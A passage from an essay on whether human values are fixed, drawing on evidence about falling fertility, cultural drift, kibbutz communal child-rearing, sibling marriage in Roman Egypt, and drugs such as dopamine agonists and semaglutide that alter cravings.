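The true figure may be lower. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, argue that humanity is probably below replacement already. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they used recent birth registrations to cut the estimate for 2026 to at most 2.19 children per woman, and they put global replacement at about 2.20. They admit that the difference is within the margin of error.

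Family size has fallen fast, but the fall has slowed since 1990. The world average dropped by about 1.7 births per woman in the roughly 25 years before 1990 and by 1.1 in the 34 years after it. The fall also slowed in percentage terms.

Family size has fallen further in South Korea than in almost any other country. The table gives the country's *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at each age at that year's rate for women of that age. The figures for 2019 and 2026 come from The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), and the others from The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*.

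| Period | Total fertility rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.92 |
| 2023 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 0.80 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.90 |

At the 2023 rate, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. The government's statisticians attribute the recovery to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. Having more people in their thirties increases the number of births, but it should hardly affect the fertility rate, which already adjusts for age.

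Changes in when women give birth may explain part of the fall and rise. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives the average age of women giving birth as 33.8, up 0.2 from the year before. If all mothers delayed their births by 0.2 years over the course of a year, a fifth of that year's births would move into the next, and the rate would drop by a fifth even if every woman eventually had as many children. Correcting for this would raise the 2025 rate from 0.8 to roughly 1.0, still less than half of replacement.

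For this reason, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distinguish annual fertility rates from the number of children women of a given generation have over their lives. They find that the lifetime number has not rebounded where it has fallen low. South Korea's recovery is too recent to count as an exception.

### Wants that used to produce children

The usual evolutionary explanation is that selection never gave people a strong desire for a particular number of descendants, because other desires already led them to have and raise children. For most of human history, people had no reliable way to prevent pregnancy, so those who enjoyed sex had babies. Those who felt tenderness towards infants kept more of them alive. People who sought status gained food, allies and mates, which also helped their children survive. Selection therefore strengthened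 all three traits. An additional wish for eight grandchildren would have changed people's behaviour very little, so selection would have favoured it only weakly.

Contraception then allowed people to have sex without having babies. Long schooling and demanding careers offered status to people who delayed having children or had few, and parents with one child could give that child all their tenderness. People still had the same wants and could satisfy them as well as before, but doing so no longer led to large families.

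This account fits some familiar behaviour. Sperm banks in the United States pay men for their donations, whereas a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay the bank to take his. Still, it is easy to invent evolutionary explanations for facts everyone already knows, so the account needs a test it could have failed.

If sex once led to children whether or not people wanted them, genes that made someone keener on children would have had little effect on family size until people could choose. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) describes research on Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the period in which Danish birth rates fell. Among the women, the *heritability* of family size, meaning the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, rose from close to zero before the fall to between 0.4 and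 0.5 during it. It was still substantial for twins born between 1953 and 1964.

The account predicts this, though other explanations are possible. Early deaths and strict marriage customs may have caused so much of the variation in earlier times that genetic differences hardly showed. Selection also tends to remove genetic differences that strongly affect reproduction, which would keep heritability low in a population whose circumstances had long been stable.

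People do want some children. In a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, reported in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, most thought two or three children ideal. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they would like or none at all. In a South Korean government survey in 2024, the average ideal number of children was 1.89.

South Korea's 2025 fertility rate is 1.3 children per woman below replacement. Only 0.2 of that gap comes from people's ideal family size being below replacement. The other 1.1 comes from people having fewer children than their ideal. Stating an ideal commits people to nothing, so these answers may exaggerate how much they want a second child. But the answers suggest that behaviour has changed much more than the value has. In high-fertility countries, some people have more children than they want, since the United Nations notes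 that unintended pregnancies remain common there. The 1960s rate of five births per woman was therefore not a good measure of how many children people wanted.

In Katja Grace's terms, the basic wants may have lasted while the means of satisfying them changed. This is little comfort to anyone who hopes that a fixed core will keep the future familiar. Sex, status and tenderness all survived, but they no longer lead to large families, which were their most important result in evolutionary terms.

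### Did small families spread as a custom?

Average family size worldwide more than halved in about two generations, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. The likely causes are wealth, new technology, the cost of children and imitation.

Rising wealth alone does not explain the fall in family size well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have lately fallen most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Qazinform reports 2025 rates of 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. All three countries are far poorer than those where such low rates first seemed normal. Thais now have fewer children than Americans, despite being poorer.

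Imitation could let small families spread before wealth does. *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl 2020) describes a puzzle that imitation would also solve. Children from large families tend to have more children themselves, and they make up a disproportionate share of each generation, so evolutionary biologists have wondered how small families became the norm. One answer is that people also learn from adults who are not their parents. Collins and Page summarise a model by Kolk and colleagues in which many people would prefer to have few children but have never seen anyone live that way. In the model, once a few people do, others copy them and the birth rate drops quickly.

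The Amish, a Protestant group in North America that keeps its distance from modern society, show how much a community's customs can matter. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that their families average more than six children. Yet they live in one of the world's richest countries and can buy contraceptives. Genes are unlikely to explain why family size differs so much between people who keep the community's rules and people who don't, although the Amish descend from a few hundred founders and so might differ somewhat genetically from their neighbours.

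None of this proves that imitation caused most of the fall. Cheaper contraception or longer schooling could have reached many countries at about the same time and produced the same pattern without imitation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that changing norms cannot explain the fall alone, and neither can housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy or smartphones.

### Hanson's cultural drift

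Hanson regards low fertility as the clearest sign of cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines his reasoning, which starts with an analogy to biology, where he thinks competition between species matters more than competition within them. Cultures used to compete similarly. A village whose customs left it hungry, childless or defenceless disappeared or adopted its neighbours' customs, so harmful customs rarely lasted. In the past two centuries, many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, and famine and war now rarely destroy one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds that norms inside the large cultures change faster than before, mostly because of activism and competition for status among elites. Hanson's argument is that nothing makes these changes useful for survival, so on average they do harm.

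When there are fewer cultures, selection has less variation to act on. Suppose that family size across cultures follows a bell curve, with an average of two children per woman and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of half a child. The most fertile of a thousand such cultures would typically have about 3.6 children per woman, while the most fertile of five would typically have only about 2.6.

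The effects of weaker selection and faster change multiply. In the earlier model of a bias, a value took random steps of size 1, and a pull removed a tenth of its distance from a resting point each time. This kept the value typically about 2.3 steps away. Here the pull represents competition between cultures, and the resting point is the most adaptive norm. If the steps become three times as large and the pull removes only a hundredth of the distance, the typical distance eventually grows to about 21 of the original steps.

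But random drift should carry some cultures towards larger families, and almost all have moved towards smaller ones. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimated separate trends for 236 countries since 1950, and 219 of them point downwards. Hanson could answer that the world's elites now share one culture, so there has been only one random path, which happened to lead down. But Jackson and Medvedev's surveys found countries' values moving apart between 1981 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a single world culture. Steady pressure from contraception, careers or costs explains the common direction better.

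Drift may do more to explain why no correction followed. Cultures could have responded to contraception with new norms that honoured large families, and a few did. In a world of many small competing cultures, those few would have grown at the expense of the rest. Hanson's theory plausibly explains why that has not yet happened on a large scale.

### Maladaptive for whom?

The word "maladaptive" can mean three things. A behaviour can be bad for a person's genes, if it leaves fewer copies of them; for a culture, if the culture loses members or influence; or for welfare, if people's lives go worse. A behaviour is often bad in one of these senses but not in another. A celibate missionary, for example, leaves no children but may make thousands of converts to his religion. The norm of small families has likewise spread to most of the world, even though the people who follow it leave fewer descendants,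 and many of those people may be happier with two children than they would have been with seven.

Hanson anticipates part of this objection in *Our Big Oops*. He grants that people may not care whether their behaviour is maladaptive if it achieves their other goals. But he replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through a lineage needs it to last. This reply applies only to people who have such long-term aims. A woman who wants an interesting career and one well-loved daughter has made no mistake by her own standards, and people who care about ideas can pass them on to other people's children.

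Low fertility may also be a sensible response to costs, in which case values need not have changed much. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. They call this speculative, but it is attractive because it shows how a modest change in costs can have a large effect on the average number of children, since people can only have a whole number of them.

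| Children | Women per 100, before | Women per 100, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 20 |
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 40 | 50 |
| Three | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In this invented example of 100 women, twenty stop at two children instead of three, and ten have none instead of two. The other seventy have as many as before, and two children is still the most common choice, but the population goes from stable to shrinking by about a fifth each generation. Geruso and Spears find that real declines have come from both more childlessness and smaller families among parents.

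Evidence on paying people to have children suggests that cost is not the only reason families have become smaller. Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to encourage births can have large effects on annual figures without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Couples respond to the money by changing when they marry or have a baby. South Korea's ministry, for example, partly attributes an 11.7% fall in marriages in September 2026 to the announcement of financial support for newlyweds from the following year.

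Subsidies cover only some of the costs, though. A mother may also lose years of her career, and each child is expensive for parents who expect to pay for tutors and university. Those expectations are also norms that could have drifted. So the cost and cultural explanations overlap, and we cannot tell them apart from a low birth rate alone.

### Selection for larger families

Natural selection still acts on humans. If family size is partly heritable, people who have many children today will pass on whatever made them want or have many, and birth rates should eventually recover. Collins and Page based a forecast on this reasoning.

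Suppose that five women have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children, an average of 2. If someone asks the ten children how many children their own mother had, the average answer is 3, because four of them come from the largest family and none from the childless woman. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should move three tenths of the way from 2 to 3, and have 2.3 children on average. In symbols, the change in fertility per generation is

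*h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

where *h*² is heritability, *f* is average fertility and *θ* is average family size as the children would report it. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that counts of independent random events tend to follow. In that distribution *θ* is always exactly 1 larger than *f*. Apart from random fluctuations, their model therefore adds 0.3 births per generation in every country that has completed its fall in fertility, however low the starting point.

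The method the United Nations used at the time assumed that fertility settles around a long-term average. Including heritability raises the projected world figure for 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman, and Europe's from 1.83 to 2.46. It also raises the projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

By the same arithmetic, if South Korea's fertility started from 0.8 and gained 0.3 per generation, it would take a little over four generations, or about 130 years, to reach 2.1. By then each new generation would be about a tenth the size of today's.

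Even that may be optimistic. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson points out that the forecast assumes that, heritability aside, world fertility will soon stop declining. The world average had already fallen to 2.2 by 2024, the level Collins and Page predicted for the end of the century. Selection presumably favoured larger families throughout the decades when families shrank, but other forces outweighed it. The speed of selection also depends on how much families differ in size. If the five women had 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 children, their children would report an average family size of 2.2, and fertility would rise by only 0.06 in a generation.

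Culture could work faster than genes. The Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, doubling every sixteen years even though a substantial share of their children left the community. At that rate they would outnumber today's world population in about 240 years. Hanson compares such growth to that of the early Christians in the Roman Empire. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson expects innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years as populations shrink, and the descendants of insular, fertile groups to take hundreds of years to replace the present civilisation.

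Leaving converts aside, such groups grow only if enough of their children stay in the group. A group whose women have six children each must keep more than 35% of them, and one whose women have three each must keep more than 70%. In *The fertility asymptote?*, Galiani and Sosa (2026) simulate this process with American and world data. They find that groups with high fertility and high retention, especially religious ones, become a larger share of the population, and that total population keeps growing. This result depends on those groups staying fertile and keeping their young people for many generations.

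The size of the fertility gap matters just as much. In *Heritability of religion and fertility*, Collins modelled the spread of a gene that inclines people towards religion. If religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, a gene that starts out rare may need several hundred generations to become dominant.

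Sex and status no longer lead reliably to children, so this kind of selection should now favour a desire for children themselves rather than just restore the older desires. Hanson expects that evolved minds will eventually value reproduction directly. That would change the supposedly fixed human core, but it could take centuries even if technology transformed the economy in decades.

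## Family feeling in the kibbutz and in Roman Egypt

The founders of the kibbutz set out to change family life, whereas nobody planned the worldwide fall in family size. Their experience is therefore a better guide to whether a determined community can train people out of old attachments. A kibbutz is a rural community in Israel whose members traditionally owned everything in common. Zionists influenced by Marxism founded the first ones early in the twentieth century. They wanted men and women to share the work equally, and they expected collective upbringing to free mothers to do their share.

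Kibbutz children lived from birth in a children's house, with others their own age and a trained caregiver. They spent two to four hours each afternoon with their parents and went back to the children's house for the night, according to *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009). Three generations grew up this way. In the late 1970s kibbutzim began to bring the children home, and by the early 1990s none still had communal upbringing. Members voted for the change, and some of the parents who wanted their children at home had slept in children's houses themselves.

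### Nights in the children's house

Just before the last kibbutzim gave up communal sleeping, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared 48 kibbutz infants aged 14 to 22 months, 23 of whom slept in communal houses and 25 at home. They used the Strange Situation, a standard test in which a mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes and then returns. A *securely attached* infant may be upset when she leaves but calms down when she returns. An *ambivalent* infant seeks and resists contact with her at the same time. A newer scoring method adds a "disorganised" category for infants with no consistent way of dealing with the separation.

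| | Slept communally | Slept at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure (original scoring) | 48% | 80% |
| Secure (newer scoring) | 26% | 60% |
| Ambivalent (newer scoring) | 30% | 8% |
| Disorganised (newer scoring) | 44% | 32% |

The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in the first row only about one time in fifty. The two groups had similar temperaments, played with their mothers in similar ways and got equally good care during the day, so Sagi and colleagues attribute the gap to communal sleeping. The infants who slept communally cried about ten times a week, and the women who came to them were usually strangers, because a different watchwoman was on duty each week. A mother who is attentive in the afternoon but absent at night may seem unreliable to an infant.

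The researchers had not assigned parents to the two arrangements at random, and every communal kibbutz in the sample voted to change within two years of the observations. Parents there may already have been unhappy, and their infants may have reacted to that. Sagi and colleagues answer that many of these kibbutzim had only been waiting for money to enlarge family homes, so the delay did not mean parents cared less about their children.

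Most of the collective upbringing did no harm that the test could detect. Four in five of the infants who slept at home were secure, though they too spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in an infants' house, usually from the age of three or four months. Infants seem to tolerate a lot of group care if someone familiar comes when they cry at night. The study can't show whether that person has to be a parent, because no kibbutz in it gave infants the same night nurse every week.

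Nearly half of the infants who slept communally were also secure by the original scoring, so communal sleeping did not rule out secure attachment. It did weaken the influence of the mothers' own security. In a later study of 45 mother-infant pairs, Sagi and his team interviewed the mothers to assess how secure they were. The mother's result matched her infant's in 76% of the pairs who slept in the same home, but in only 40% of those who slept apart.

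### Who did the laundry

Like communal sleeping, the equal division of work between men and women did not last. Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher found in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975) that women had come to do most of the childcare, teaching, cooking and laundry, while men did most of the farming and industrial work.

When the anthropologist Melford Spiro studied kibbutz children in the 1950s, he expected culture to explain how men and women behaved. He changed his mind in *Gender and Culture* (1979). Women born on the kibbutz grew up with an ideology that attributed differences between the sexes to culture, yet they valued motherhood more than the founders had. Spiro attributed this mainly to "precultural" dispositions, which people have before any culture shapes them. His evidence came from how kibbutz children behaved. He also thought that women who found motherhood rewarding had less need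 to seek status in men's jobs, but he admitted that the data were too limited for a firm verdict.

The rival explanation is that the kibbutz never began with equality. *The Zionist Women's Movement in Palestine, 1911–1927* (1981) points out that Labor Zionism was committed to social equality but did not take up the emancipation of women, perhaps because socialists assumed it would follow automatically. Sylvie Fogiel-Bijaoui argues in a Jewish Women's Archive entry that the kibbutz equated womanhood with motherhood. The caregivers and night guards in the children's houses were women, which supports her argument. Collective upbringing moved childcare from mothers to other women and left most men out of it. A kibbutz would have had to put men in the nursery and the laundry to find out whether men and women would share the work if they had the chance.

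Economic change also contributed. Kibbutzim later introduced different pay for different jobs, which the Jewish Women's Archive entry describes as the final blow to the egalitarian ideology. A special female attachment to children can't explain why a community stops paying everyone the same. Equal pay, communal sleeping for children and equal work all gave way, which suggests that the kibbutz was adapting to the richer, more individualistic society around it.

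*Women in the Changing Kibbutz Economy* reports a survey of 790 members chosen to represent 250 secular kibbutzim. Women felt much the same as men about the changes under way, but fewer women than men thought kibbutz life suited them. If women had gone back to domestic work because they wanted to, they should have been at least as content as the men. The survey is only weak evidence against Spiro, because women may have disliked other things about the kibbutz.

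Outside norms explain the infants' behaviour poorly. An eighteen-month-old does not know how families live in Tel Aviv, although she may notice that her mother is uneasy. So the case for a biological bias is stronger for communal sleeping than for women's work. The kibbutzim also abandoned communal sleeping within about fifteen years, whereas under the weak pull described in the opening section, a society recovers only half the lost distance in seven generations. Probably the pull towards keeping one's children close at night is strong, and outside pressure and new money also sped up the change.

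### Growing up together

The children's houses also provided an accidental test of a second supposed universal. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up close together from early childhood feel an innate aversion to sex with each other. Natural selection would favour this aversion, because close relatives who mate tend to have less healthy children. Westermarck thought it would arise between any children who grew up together, related or not, because people have no instinctive way to recognise relatives. He also thought the aversion led to the incest taboo. If he was right on both points, a biological disposition produced a moral value found in almost every society.

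Shepher collected records of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim. According to Shor and Simchai, only 14 couples came from the same children's group, and none of those couples had been together for all of their first six years. (The abstract of his 1971 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, gives the number of marriages within a group as zero, presumably because it leaves out couples who had spent some of those years apart.) Shepher calculated that about 4% of marriages, or roughly 110, should have come from within such small groups. He concluded that living together up to the age of six creates a lasting aversion. He also maintained that the avoidance was voluntary, since parents would have been pleased by such marriages.

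Marriage records are a poor measure of desire, though. Most young people left for the army after school and met many possible partners there. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis by John Hartung, who found that marriages within groups were about as common as expected once he accounted for these other possible partners. Hartung's and Shepher's conclusions conflict, and choosing between them depends on assumptions about whom else people could have married.

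Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 men and women from 22 kibbutzim about the peers they had lived with from birth to at least the age of six. Of the interviewees, 53% had felt attracted to at least one of these peers, 43% had been indifferent, and only two women reported aversion. Yet only three people had had full consensual sex with a member of their group. Half of the interviewees said they had not wanted to damage the group, and 21 mentioned messages that such relationships were wrong. Only ten said their peers were like siblings. A woman who dated a former classmate in her twenties remembered people asking her whether it was incest. These accounts make Shepher's claim that nobody discouraged such couples hard to believe.

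The interviews are weaker evidence against Westermarck than they appear from the percentages. The study counted interviewees as attracted if they had ever desired even one peer, and the average group contained about six peers of the opposite sex. Most people are not attracted to everyone they meet, so one attraction among six could still be fewer than normal. Shor concedes that the study lacked a comparison with outsiders, and some interviewees said they had been less attracted to their peers than to other people.

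Other critics suspected that the interviewers had heard what they hoped to hear, and that most interviewees were too young to have had the classic upbringing. Shor and Simchai (2012) replied to the second criticism in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*. According to Shor's summary of the reply, everyone in the sample had slept, eaten and washed communally until at least age six.

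Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people raised on kibbutzim and concluded that Westermarck was right. But according to Shor, only the men were less attracted to people of the opposite sex they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck's theory predicts. The women were more attracted to them. Both sexes also condemned sex between siblings much more severely than sex between classmates, even though kibbutz children spent far more time with classmates than with siblings. If the taboo simply expressed an aversion produced by growing up together, the two judgements should have been closer.

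The strongest evidence for Westermarck comes from northern Taiwan, where some families adopted a small girl, raised her with their son and later married the two to each other. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple met on their wedding day. In his results from more than 14,000 marriages, as summarised by Shor and Simchai, couples in major marriages had 25% more children, and those in minor marriages were two and a half times as likely to divorce.

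Adopted girls may have resented their treatment, and minor marriages had lower status, so either might explain part of the effect. But the effect was larger when the girl was adopted younger, especially before age three. Low status can't easily explain that, because a bride adopted at two and a bride adopted at eight were both in minor marriages. Growing up together therefore probably reduces attraction, but it doesn't remove it, since minor marriages still produced more than four children on average.

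### Husbands who were brothers

In Roman Egypt, parents regularly married their sons to their daughters. The evidence is unusually good because Roman officials took a census every 14 years for tax purposes, and about 300 of the returns survive on papyrus, giving each person's name, age and parents. Scheidel (1997), in *Brother–Sister Marriage in Roman Egypt*, analysed the returns using counts published by Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier in 1994. He used only returns from the Arsinoite district, south-west of modern Cairo, because other districts had left too few for a useful count.

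Of 102 marriages recorded there, 20 were between full siblings and four between half siblings. The table counts both kinds together.

| Census years | Town of Arsinoe | Surrounding villages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AD 11–89 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| AD 103–187 | 17 of 46 | 7 of 34 |
| AD 201–257 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 14 |

The town's 37% is close to the highest rate possible, because so many children died that only about 40% of couples had both a son and a daughter who lived long enough to marry. Scheidel thinks that the small sample makes the figure too high and that the true rate was 25 to 30%. Even at that rate, more than half of the families who could marry a son to a daughter did so. If the returns are typical of the whole town, Arsinoe had between 1,400 and 2,250 married couples who were full siblings.

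Sabine Huebner proposed that the husbands in the census's brother-sister marriages may have been adopted sons. Up to 30% of fathers in such a population had no son to inherit from them, and in much of the eastern Mediterranean such a man could adopt his daughter's husband, who then legally became his wife's brother. If Egyptians did the same, these marriages reflect a common inheritance strategy and have little to do with incest.

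Remijsen and Clarysse reject this in *Incest or Adoption?* (2010). They note that ancient writers regarded marriage between siblings as peculiar to the Egyptians, which would be unlikely if their neighbours had the same custom. No papyrus links these marriages to adoption. Families that adopted because they had no son should also have had fewer sons than others, and an adopted man would usually have had a name from his original family, but the household sizes and names don't fit this. Scheidel adds that some returns describe a wife as her husband's sister "of the same father and the same mother". Huebner's explanation could hold for a few couples, but the traditional reading is better supported.

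Nobody knows why the custom became popular. Egyptians apparently believed that it was ancient, and Roman rule made private property more important, so families may have wanted to keep their land and houses together. Parents arranged these marriages, so we can't tell from the returns what the couples felt. But the returns do list their children, and some of the largest families belonged to full siblings, so any aversion was too weak to keep such couples from having children.

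Marriage between full siblings should have done considerable biological harm. Scheidel estimates that about 53% of ordinary children died before the age of ten, and that about 60% of the children of full siblings would have. A woman married to her brother would have needed seven births rather than six to replace herself and her husband. The returns show no sign of this harm, but there are too few of them to reveal it reliably. Parents may not have noticed it either, because more than half of all children died young.

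Sibling marriages disappear from the returns after 187. The third-century sample contains only 19 couples, but some sibling marriages would probably appear among them if the custom had been as common as before. The custom may have declined simply because the emperor Caracalla made almost all free people in the empire Roman citizens in 212, and Roman law forbade citizens to marry their siblings. Accumulated harm from inbreeding is another possible cause, as Scheidel notes, but this is speculative. Christianity had too little influence at that date to be the cause.

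### Rules that almost everyone approves

If a rule as widespread as the ban on sibling marriage can lapse in a whole town, the best candidates for a fixed moral core are more general rules. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Almost all the judgements they found were favourable. A larger follow-up study, which used software to read the accounts, found much the same.

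These findings are evidence against the idea that people can come to value anything. But the rules they describe are so general that they exclude very little. A father in Arsinoe who kept the farm in the family by marrying his daughter to his son was helping his relatives, and so was a Taiwanese mother who raised her son's future wife. The surveys also don't show which rule takes priority when two conflict. Kibbutz founders asked parents to put the group ahead of the family, and their grandchildren put the family first, though both generations approved of helping family and group alike.

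Near-universal approval also doesn't show that biology is responsible. A society that despised people for returning favours would have trouble surviving, whatever its members were born with. Communities of quite different creatures might need the same rules to survive.

The evidence from family life points to biases that people can act against, though doing so causes harm, and it gives no example of a hard limit. The harm was sometimes serious, including divorce among Taiwanese couples and distress among kibbutz infants. In Egypt, the surviving records are too sparse to show how couples were affected. None of these societies could change the disposition itself, as drugs or gene editing might, so the harm continued for as long as the custom lasted.

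The ability to pay also matters, and growing wealth may not always carry values further from their origins. Many of the last communal kibbutzim already wanted their children at home and were waiting until they could afford the extra bedrooms, so faster economic growth would have brought them back to ordinary family life sooner.

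## Drugs and genes that change what people want

The founders of the kibbutz changed where children slept, but parents still wanted their children nearby. A drug can sometimes change what people want. Doctors discovered this by accident when medicines for Parkinson's disease made some patients gamble compulsively.

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in the response to rewards. *Dopamine agonists* are drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. They help patients move but probably also overstimulate the brain's reward circuits, as Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) explain in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*. Some patients then develop an *impulse control disorder*, such as a compulsion to gamble, shop, have sex or binge on food.

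Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for the DOMINION study (2010). They found at least one of these disorders in 13.6% of patients and a gambling problem in 5%. MDedge's report on an early presentation of the results gives rates of 17% among patients on dopamine agonists and 7% among the others. Weintraub's team chose patients at random from those attending specialist clinics, while most earlier evidence had come from case reports and small samples. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*.

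The interviews counted only current problems, so they missed people who had recovered or would develop a problem later. Jean-Christophe Corvol's team followed 411 patients, many of them on dopamine agonists, and about 45% developed an impulse control disorder within five years (reported in The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*).

Patients on these drugs may differ from other patients in other ways, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the drugs cause it. A risk that rises with the dose is better evidence. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found an impulse control disorder in 12.7% of 613 patients, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. Affected patients were also more likely than other patients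 to have had such a disorder before, or to have always been impulsive, so in many cases the drug probably strengthens an existing tendency.

Some evidence suggests that the urges fade when patients stop taking the drug. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most impulsive behaviours were less common among people who had stopped than among those still taking it. Some people presumably stopped because of a compulsion, which should have made the behaviours more common in that group, so the lower rates suggest that many of these people improved. But a survey taken at a single time can't show how quickly or fully they improved.

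Most of these compulsions exaggerate ordinary pleasures, but Scanferla and Djamshidian also list *punding*, which does not. A patient with punding may spend hours sorting buttons or taking a radio apart for no reason. A drug can apparently make a person want something almost as empty as Katja Grace's growing number in a ledger.

### Drugs that make people want less

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. The best known is semaglutide. In a trial described in *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies*, 30 adults with obesity took semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. When they could eat as much as they liked, they ate 24% less on the drug. In a longer trial, which *Beyond Weight Loss* summarises, 88 people on semaglutide still had better control of their cravings after two years than 86 people on a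 placebo, but the two groups' ratings of hunger and fullness differed only at week 20.

Patients also began to report that they had lost interest in alcohol, and at least three randomised trials have since tested semaglutide on people with alcohol use disorder. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Danish patients with obesity who wanted treatment for their drinking. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) reports one that deliberately recruited people who were not trying to drink less. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes a trial by Joseph Schacht's team in Colorado, which tested a daily pill instead of an injection. The table compares each drug group with its placebo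 group.

| | Klausen and colleagues | Hendershot and colleagues | Schacht's team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 108 | 48 | 50 |
| Length of treatment | 26 weeks | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Everyday craving | Fell more | Fell more | Fell more |
| Days of heavy drinking | Fell more | Fell more | Fell more |
| No clear effect on | Days without alcohol | Days without alcohol, average drinks per day | Craving when shown alcohol, average drinks per day |

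The Danish patients had been drinking heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end of the trial, this had fallen to about five days with semaglutide and nine with the placebo. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. Everyone was also offered therapy, so the placebo group made most of the same improvement, but patients on semaglutide improved considerably more. A blood marker of drinking improved only in the semaglutide group, which suggests that patients were not simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

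These trials are small, and side effects may have let some participants guess which treatment they were getting. More than half of the Danish patients on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7% on the placebo. An earlier trial of a similar drug, exenatide, found no overall effect on heavy drinking. Only 58 of its 127 participants completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Singh and Das (2026) write in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that no randomised trial has shown the benefit lasting after treatment stops.

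GLP-1 drugs already reach a large part of the population, though American regulators approved semaglutide for obesity only in 2021. Harvard Gazette's *About half of drinkers on GLP-1s say they imbibed less* (2026) describes a survey of 2,009 American adults, of whom 368 had taken a GLP-1 drug. Among those who drank when they started, 106 said they then drank less, or about 5% of everyone surveyed. Some of them may have cut down for other reasons.

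Most adults have settled opinions, but drugs can change their desires within weeks. This gives some support to Hanson's view that people could change quickly without advanced AI, at least in what they crave.

### Is a craving a value?

A patient might start gambling after his doctor prescribes a dopamine agonist. If he hates what he is doing and asks for a different medicine, he wants to gamble but also wishes he didn't want to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in 1971 in terms of *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to desire.

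People usually both want and approve of what they value. The drug changed what the accountant wants but not what he approves of, and he relies on his approval when he decides how to live. It seems more accurate to say that the drug changed his urges than that it changed his values.

Another patient might say that he wasted sixty years being careful and has finally learned to enjoy himself. He approves of his new urges, so the drug has changed his values too, or at least what he says about them. Such approval may be common when the new urge is harmless. In the PRISM survey, 14.7% of patients reported "hobbyism", an excessive absorption in a hobby, and a patient with a new passion for model trains may see nothing wrong with it.

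GLP-1 drugs mostly seem to help people do what they already meant to do. A 65-year-old man with diabetes, quoted in *Patients’ experiences with GLP1-RAs*, said that losing his craving for sugar made it easier to keep his weight down. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a six-week trial of a related drug, people's appetite fell sharply, but their deliberate effort to limit what they ate ("cognitive restraint") did not change.

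Hendershot's volunteers are a harder case because they had no plan to drink less. On semaglutide, they drank on about as many days as before but had fewer drinks on those days. Apparently they still thought a drink was worth having but felt less need for another.

A changed urge could still change someone's values later. Someone who stops craving alcohol may spend less time with friends who drink and come to prefer other company. If appetite became easy to control, people might also stop admiring self-control. The trials can't show whether either happens, because they were too short and measured other things.

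### What heritability leaves open
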